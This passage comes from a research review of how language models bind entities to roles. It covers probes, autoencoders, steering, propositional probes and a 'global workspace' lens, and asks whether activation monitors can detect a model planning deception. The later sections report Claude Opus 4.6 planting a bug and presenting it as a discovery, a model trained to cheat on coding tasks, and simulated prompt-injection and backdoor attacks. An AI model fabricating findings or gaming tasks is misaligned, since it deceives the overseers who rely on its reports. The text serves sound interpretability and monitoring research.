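The low score for the full address is weaker evidence against the dictionary than it seems. Since the address is a sum of two parts, a good dictionary would have features for entities and for relations, but none for their combinations. If the 1,000 combinations come from 100 entities and 10 relations, a perfect feature for one entity would be active for ten combinations. As a detector of any one of them, it would have a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.18, close to the observed score. The scores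 for the separate parts are stronger evidence, because a good dictionary should have captured those parts. At the output of the head that writes the address, entities averaged only 0.585 and relations 0.778.

Researchers may also miss some relational information when they record only whether a feature is active, rather than how strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* examines a toy transformer that copies two items in order and represents the order by the relative size of its features. One autoencoder feature tracked how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. Rescaling that feature swapped 49.8 per cent of all outputs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trace autoencoders' failures on new combinations to the dictionary, the set of directions an autoencoder learns, which were substantially wrong. A better method of choosing which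 directions to activate did not eliminate these failures.

A probe's weights also do not show which features matter to the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B. They ranked autoencoder features by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's true-or-false answer, and only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings. Deleting 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked high only by probe weight and 1 per cent for random features. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence. The difference was also smaller on held-out data, at 12.2 per cent for the shared features and 8.5 per cent for the probe-only ones.

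### Correct bindings behind wrong answers

If a probe can decode information that a model doesn't use, the model might hold the right binding and still answer wrongly. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) measured how often this happens in 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt paired eight entities with eight one-word tasks, added 64 random tokens and asked for one entity's task. A linear probe read the vector at the last token. The team used separate sets of trials to train the probe, choose its layer and test it.

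On the trials a model got wrong, the probe found the right task 19.6 percentage points more often than the 12.5 per cent expected from picking one of the eight at random (95 per cent interval 10.1 to 29.6). This average covers 14 models, because the other two made too few errors to measure. The probe recovered 65 per cent of the missed bindings in OPT-1.3B and 64 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, but did worse than chance in Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

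The baseline of 12.5 per cent is slightly too low because errors aren't spread evenly over a list. If a model usually gets the last few items right, a probe that always named an early item would beat 12.5 per cent on the failures without reading any binding. To address this, the researchers ran a swapped-query control, in which they kept each list fixed and asked about all eight entities in turn. A probe that relied on position or on which words were present would then score exactly 12.5 per cent. The actual probes scored 37.1 points higher on average and beat the baseline in 15 of 16 models.

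That control seems to include trials the models got right, so it shows that the probes read bindings in general but is weaker evidence about the failed trials. In a second implementation, with four pairs and no filler, the probes again found the right binding on failed trials at rates well above chance in all eight models tested.

Some of the failures may occur because the model's output favours certain words regardless of the prompt. A probe trained on hundreds of trials can learn to discount that preference, but the model's output isn't corrected for it. Applying Feng and Steinhardt's correction for such biases would show how many failures remain.

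Disagreement between the probe and the model was a useful sign that an answer might be wrong. The score tested was the probe's confidence, made negative whenever the two disagreed. It separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had no clear advantage over the entropy of the model's output, which needs no probe.

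### Steering towards the probe's answer

The team then tried to repair the errors without using the correct answers. Let *e* be the word the model gave, *ĉ* the word the probe decoded, and *μ* the average vector for trials on which a given word is correct. The edit to the last token's vector *h* was

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e}{\lVert\mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e\rVert}$$

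When *α* is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as *h*. There is no edit when the probe and the model agree. These trials had six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept | Repaired by a random direction | Repaired when given the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% | 8% | 94% |
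| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% | 5% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% | 18% | 100% |

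Steering raised accuracy in every model, by 16.8 points on average (interval 6.6 to 28.0), but it also made some correct answers wrong. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it corrected about 21 answers out of 100 trials and made about 12 wrong, which was more than a third of the answers that had been right.

The last column shows two reasons for failure. Qwen2.5-1.5B responds well when the target is correct, so its weak result comes from the probe's mistakes. DeepSeek-Coder hardly responds even to the correct word, so no probe could have helped much at that layer. Results were similar for four smaller non-Pythia models steered at a fixed layer. Steering repaired at most 18.9 per cent of their errors, and giving the correct word repaired only 13.0 to 37.8 per cent.

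In a separate test, the researchers inserted the probe's answer into the prompt as text, and DeepSeek-Coder gained 40.7 points. That gain is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the probe found the right binding in only 14 per cent of the model's failures.

These repairs show that the probe is often correct and that later layers respond to the added direction, but not that the model normally uses the signal the probe reads. The vector *μ* represents a particular word being the answer, so adding it may just supply that word. Steering towards a wrong word from the same list would test this. If the wrong word could be produced just as easily, the edit would be supplying an answer rather than strengthening a binding.

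The pattern didn't extend to bindings that change. On failed trials in Pythia-1.4B, the probe found the right answer 30.7 per cent of the time when a later instruction overwrote the binding, and 28.4 per cent when the binding held only within a stated part of the text. Ravulapalli and colleagues describe both figures as near the baseline. Explaining the overwriting rule in the prompt didn't help. These results fit Oh and Demberg's finding that models apply a change only when a question calls for it. If the model fails to apply the change, its vectors may never contain the updated binding.

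### Why other repairs failed

Other researchers have found that a model's errors are hard to correct even when a probe detects what the model missed. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent care. A probe separated urgent from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance, but the model flagged only 45 per cent of the urgent ones. Their best method corrected 24 per cent of the missed cases but undid 6 per cent of the correct detections. Setting 20 autoencoder features to the levels typical of recognised emergencies changed no answers.

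The gap between what the model represented and what it answered is probably smaller than those figures suggest. A better method of classifying replies raised the model's detection rate to 73 per cent. The probe may also have used the source of each case as a clue, since doctors wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only the source would score 0.83. The steering was also handicapped because the probe read an average over all tokens, but the researchers edited only the last one. Jiang argues that probe and intervention must act on the same vector.

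Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, had even less success with trivia questions. They steered seven models along the direction that separated right from wrong answers, at six strengths, without correcting any answers. Such a direction may indicate that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't specify the right one, and some of the models may never have learned the facts. In the binding task, by contrast, the prompt supplies the answer and the probe identifies a particular word. Ravulapalli and colleagues also note this difference in what the probes target, and say they haven't tried their method on the other tasks.

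Results also depend on the stage of training. A follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), found that the probe's accuracy, the model's accuracy and the success of probe-guided repair changed differently across training checkpoints. During post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, a probe kept from an earlier checkpoint also gave different results from one refitted at each step. A drop in an old probe's accuracy may therefore mean only that the model now represents the binding in another form.

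## What bindings reveal about a model's reasoning

The sentence "The model plans to deceive the user" describes a dangerous model. With the roles reversed, "The user plans to deceive the model", it describes a dishonest user, although the concepts haven't changed. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to explain what a safety monitor has to detect. Such a monitor would inspect a model's activations to look for plans that its output doesn't mention. If it detected "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" but not their roles, it would have to flag both sentences or neither.

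### Turning activations into statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt turned a model's activations into statements such as LivesIn(Alice, France). An earlier probe, from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), compared the activations of a model that had read about a beaker with every possible state of the beaker and picked the best match. Scoring whole statements becomes impractical as their number grows. Feng and colleagues' texts draw on 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which allow 4,260 different statements. Propositional probes instead detect these 131 items separately and then identify which belong together.

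The first step uses four domain probes, one each for names, countries, foods and occupations. A domain probe has a vector $u_i$ for each item on its list and compares it with the activation *h* at each token:

$$P(h)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_i\,u_i\cdot h & \text{if }\max_i u_i\cdot h>\tau\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The vector for France is the average activation for "France" minus the average over all countries. The threshold *τ* prevents the probe from outputting a country at words such as "lives". The researchers applied the probes at layer 20 of Tulu-2-13B, a 40-layer version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

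So far, the method has produced an unordered set of concepts, such as Alice, Bob, France and Peru. To pair them, it has to compare their binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt had shown how to swap binding IDs, but not which directions they occupy or how a person's ID corresponds to a country's.

To find out, Feng and colleagues erased the labels and searched for changes that would restore them. They moved Alice's and Bob's labels to the midpoint between the two and did the same for France and Peru, which left the model guessing. They then added a vector *x* at "Alice" and a vector *y* at "France", and subtracted the same vectors at "Bob" and "Peru". Let *F*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the model names the right country, averaged over questions about both people. Changing only the people's vectors can't help while the countries' labels are identical, so for small changes *F* depends on *x*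 and *y* jointly:

$$F(x,y)\approx\tfrac12+x^{\top}Hy,\qquad H=\nabla_x\nabla_yF(0,0)$$

An entry of *H* is large and positive if increasing one component at the person and another at the country together restores the pairing. A singular value decomposition, $H=USV^{\top}$, ranks directions by the strength of this effect. The top 50, in a space of 5,120 dimensions, were enough to capture the binding. The similarity between two activations is then

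$$d(h_s,h_t)=h_s^{\top}\,U_{50}\,S_{50}^{2}\,U_{50}^{\top}\,h_t$$

and the method assigns each country, food and occupation to the name with the highest similarity.

The researchers computed *H* from texts about two people, then used texts about three to test whether it captured the model's labels in general. When they swapped the 50-dimensional part of the activations between any two of the three names, the model swapped those people's countries. A subspace trained by gradient descent to make such swaps in two-person texts failed for the second and third person, and random subspaces failed altogether.

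One of their plots bears on whether a later word inherits an entity's label or gets one from its own place in the order. The text introduces Greg and then Laura, and continues "The latter likes cheese, whereas the former likes spinach." The activations at "the latter" resembled Laura's and those at "the former" resembled Greg's, even though the phrases appear in the opposite order to the names. This favours inheritance, at least for phrases that refer back to a person, but it is only one example and was not tested with an intervention.

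### When the probes and the answers disagree

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on fixed templates, then tested them on stories GPT-3.5 had written from the same kinds of facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly, allowing only answers from the lists. The table gives the Jaccard index, the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the output and the answer key combined. The percentages are the share of texts with all six statements right and none wrong.

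| Text | Direct questions | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 (100%) | 0.99 (97%) |
| Stories | 0.98 (93%) | 0.90 (55%) |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 (40%) | 0.78 (26%) |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 (7%) | 0.99 (98%) |
| Stories after the same instruction | 0.48 (4%) | 0.90 (55%) |
| Spanish stories after the same instruction | 0.51 (6%) | 0.76 (24%) |
| Spanish stories, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0.00 (0%) | 0.68 (9%) |

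A method with no binding would still score above zero. If it found every item and assigned them all to one person, it would produce three true statements and three false ones. The output and the answer key would share three of nine different statements, for a score of 3/9, or 0.33. The probes scored almost exactly this when the researchers replaced the binding subspace with a random one, so the 0.90 on stories reflects real pairing of items with people.

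Most of the remaining errors seem to come from failing to find the right items. In the stories, the domain probes found exactly the right names in 99 per cent of texts, the right countries in 92 per cent, the right occupations in 88 per cent and the right foods in 85 per cent. If these errors were independent, all four would be right in 68 per cent of texts, not far above the 55 per cent in which every statement was correct. For the Spanish stories, the same calculation gives 35 per cent, and the actual figure was 26 per cent.

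The instruction to answer the opposite simulates a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in text that the model will read. The fine-tuned model simulates a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which here was Spanish text. In both cases, the statements decoded by the probes matched the text much more closely than the model's answers did. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully.

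That conclusion is plausible, but these cases are fairly easy. A model has to interpret the text correctly before it can give the opposite of the right answer. The fine-tuning rewarded wrong answers but created little pressure to change how the model represents the story. The probes also recovered facts stated in the prompt rather than a belief or plan that the model formed itself.

A third test used texts that described, for example, a male nurse and a female CEO. Both the model's answers and the binding similarities were less accurate when the text went against a gender stereotype, though the similarities were less biased than the answers. A stereotype can therefore affect the binding itself, and a probe would then reproduce the error.

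Propositional probes also can't determine who deceives whom. They infer LivesIn from the attribute being a country rather than detecting the relation itself, so "Alice fled Peru" would presumably produce LivesIn(Alice, Peru). The similarity measure is also symmetric ($d(h_s,h_t)=d(h_t,h_s)$), so it could show that "model" and "user" belong to the same event, but not which of them is deceiving the other. Feng and colleagues leave roles and changing facts to future work. They also found that the measure did not clearly separate the second and third person in a text about three people.

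Monitoring facts that change would need a different method, because a monitor is unlikely to find the current state of everything in one place. Tang and colleagues confirmed this for the boxes, in both Llama 3.1 70B and CodeLlama.

### The words a model is ready to say

Wes Gurnee and co-authors at Anthropic took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), one that needs no list of items or relations chosen in advance. For any activation, their Jacobian lens estimates which words it makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, which gives the change in each component of an output for a small change in each component of an input. The lens averages the Jacobians from layer *ℓ* to the final layer:

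$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average covers 1,000 texts, all positions *t* in each text, and all positions *t′* from *t* onwards. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. The matrix $W_U$ turns the model's last vector into a score for every token, so the result is a ranked list of tokens.

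When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider component of the activations with an ant component changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

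Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a direction for one token. Gurnee and co-authors define the verbalizable workspace, or J-space, as all the vectors that can be formed by combining a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. Any activation splits into a workspace part and a remainder. For the concepts they tested, the workspace part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Yet swapping in a new concept's workspace part put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent.

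The name comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small share of its information available to many processes at once. The researchers found that some tasks depend on the model's workspace much more than others. Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, brought accuracy close to zero on two-step questions but barely affected questions whose answer the model could copy from a passage. Finding such an answer often depends on who did what, so the model may not need the workspace for much of its ordinary retrieval of bound items, such as retrieval by a lookback.

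Gurnee and co-authors point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. They leave open whether the model's workspace includes such relations.

Two of the paper's safety audits show why the question matters. In one, someone tried to deceive Claude Opus 4.5 with invented search results, and the lens listed "fake", "fraud" and "injection". In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens again listed "fake", but this time the model was the deceiver. The difference is clear from the transcripts but not from the word "fake" alone. Emotions raise the same difficulty, because earlier research cited in the paper found that models use the same directions for an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant.

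### Looking for roles in the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the workspace records roles in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 3 12B and an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. Their 2,400 sentences used three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. The sentences differed in who acted, who was mentioned first and the grammatical construction. The researchers trained linear probes to tell whether a given person was the agent (the one acting) or the patient (the one acted on). The table shows accuracy at the last token of the sentence, for pairs that also appeared in the probe's training data. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

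| Part of the vector | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of 16 dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace part, built from 16 word directions | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The workspace part reveals little about roles. But in the Gemma models the random subspace did less than two points better, so these figures don't show that the workspace specifically excludes roles. Almost any small part of the vector would lack most of this information. The comparison also slightly favours the random subspace, because it uses the same 16 directions for every sentence, while the workspace method picks new ones for each vector. Probes that multiply components together, which is necessary to read a tensor product, did no better on the workspace.

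The high scores for the full stream did not hold for new people. When the researchers trained the probe on two pairs of people and tested it on the third, accuracy at the last token fell to 28.3 per cent for the full stream and about 32 per cent for the workspace. A probe that had learned a general notion of agent would do better than chance on new people.

One likely reason the probe fails on new pairs is that the last token doesn't indicate which of the two people the label describes. A probe trained on the first pair can learn to recognise sentences in which the doctor acts, but this training doesn't establish whether the driver or the passenger corresponds to the doctor. That wouldn't explain why the probe scores below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the probing setup. The 98 per cent therefore shows that roles are readable for familiar pairs, but not that the model represents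 them in one general form.

Probing at the word for the person is a better test because the label there is unambiguous. Accuracy on new pairs was 59 to 64 per cent for the full stream and 51 to 52 per cent for the workspace. The stream still did better, but by a much smaller margin. In Qwen, a random subspace scored 71.3 per cent and the full stream 59.4. Part of a vector can't contain more information than the whole, so the scores must also reflect how much a probe overfits when trained on just two pairs of people.

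### Removing and steering the workspace

The next experiment tested whether the models need the workspace to assign roles. Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at one layer and asked questions such as "Who treated someone?" Removing directions could also make the model forget who the people are. As a control, the researchers therefore asked which person matched a professional cue. The binding-specific damage is

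$$\Delta=\frac{M_{\text{bind}}-M'_{\text{bind}}}{M_{\text{bind}}}-\frac{M_{\text{recall}}-M'_{\text{recall}}}{M_{\text{recall}}}$$

where *M* is the average margin, in log-odds, by which the model favours the right person before the removal, and *M′* is the margin afterwards. The table gives the results for removal at the word for the person.

| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Binding-specific damage | Same, random directions |
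|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.3% | 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.0% | 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Dawlah and colleagues report damage in one of three models, Gemma 3 27B. The smaller Gemma model had almost the same score, but they discounted it because its role and recall questions failed their preset requirement of equal difficulty. That result is inconclusive and isn't evidence that the model doesn't need its workspace, so the true proportion may be higher than one in three.

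The negative result is clearest in Qwen, where removing the workspace directions changed the vectors about five times as much as removing random ones but had almost no effect on binding. Later layers may still have restored what was removed. Gurnee and co-authors removed word directions across a band of layers, which makes such recovery harder. Removing the workspace directions at the last token of the sentence did no binding-specific damage in any of the three models.

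The damage in Gemma 3 27B also appeared with two other lenses. One of them, the R-lens, is the same estimator with a different way of computing gradients, according to its release notes, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. The agreement therefore shows that the result doesn't depend on how the gradients are computed. It isn't a separate test of relational structure, although Dawlah and colleagues at one point describe the R-lens as finding which relations are present.

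The last experiment steered the model towards naming a particular person as the agent. One set of four sentences illustrates the scoring. When the doctor treated the lawyer, the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" were 8.75 in the active sentence and 8.37 in the passive one. When the lawyer treated the doctor, they were −2.38 and −1.00. The averages are 8.56 and −1.69, a gap of 10.25 between the roles. A vector that adds 1 in all four cases makes "doctor" a more likely answer without changing the gap, so only a change in the gap would suggest an effect on the role.

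In Gemma 3 12B, steering moved the answers by 0.94 in one direction and 0.99 in the other, while a random vector moved them by 0.01. But steering changed the gap no more than a vector for someone who wasn't in the sentence did. The gap results were similar in the other two models.

This null result is weak evidence about the workspace, partly because of how the researchers chose the steering vector. They averaged the gradient that raises one person's score over the other's across sentences in which that person acted and sentences in which that person was acted upon. Such a vector makes the model more likely to output "doctor" regardless of who treated whom, so there was little reason to expect it to change the gap.

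The editing method also failed its own check. Exchanging the workspace component for "doctor" with the one for "nurse" should have changed the answer's probability by at least 0.05, but the largest change in any of the three models was 0.0048. An edit that fails to swap these two concepts can't show whether the workspace holds the doctor's role. Gurnee and co-authors had made their successful swaps at every token, which may explain the difference. Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that their edit may have been too weak, and propose calibrating it against a patch from a sentence with the roles reversed.

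### What a monitor could conclude

Dawlah and colleagues conclude that a monitor based on the workspace would show what a model reports about roles, but not the bindings behind the report. Their data support the narrower claim that, in three open models reading simple sentences, the most active words in the workspace are a poor guide to who did what. This may not hold for the Claude models that Gurnee and co-authors studied.

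A list of words can still be enough to identify who fills a role when the context leaves only one candidate. Gurnee and co-authors asked a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks to write an ordinary function that checks credit card numbers. At the start of its reply, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick", but it did not show them for a version of the model without that training. Nobody in the prompt deceives anyone, so the words most likely describe the model itself. If the prompt were an email thread about fraud, the same words could describe the emails.

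Anthropic also invited an outside researcher to assess the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the researcher reports reproducing the main findings in Qwen3.6-27B, though not the results on poetry and arithmetic. The reviewer expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations for a model's behaviour but less good at confirming them, and to produce many false positives. One likely source of these is that the lens's output doesn't show roles, so the same words can appear whether a model has spotted a fraud or is committing one.

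A monitor could use the lens to flag a passage, then look elsewhere in the residual stream for roles, meaning who does what to whom. It would need to apply a role probe at the words for each participant, and the probe would have to work on participants and verbs absent from its training data. To check that the model uses what the probe finds, researchers could patch in the activations at "the model" and "the user" from a sentence with the roles reversed, and see whether the model changes its answer about who plans to deceive whom.

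Even a probe that passed would have been tested only on sentences the model reads. The model's own plan may involve no written sentence, and so no words "model" and "user" to carry the labels. The model might represent its own part in a plan by default, without an explicit binding. Gurnee and co-authors found some support for this. When a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the lens lists "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the assistant's turn begins. This happens in the fully trained model but not in the version before post-training. An unattributed concept may therefore often reflect the assistant's own view. But a monitor that always assumed so would have wrongly flagged Claude Opus 4.5 for fraud when the model was reading about someone else's.
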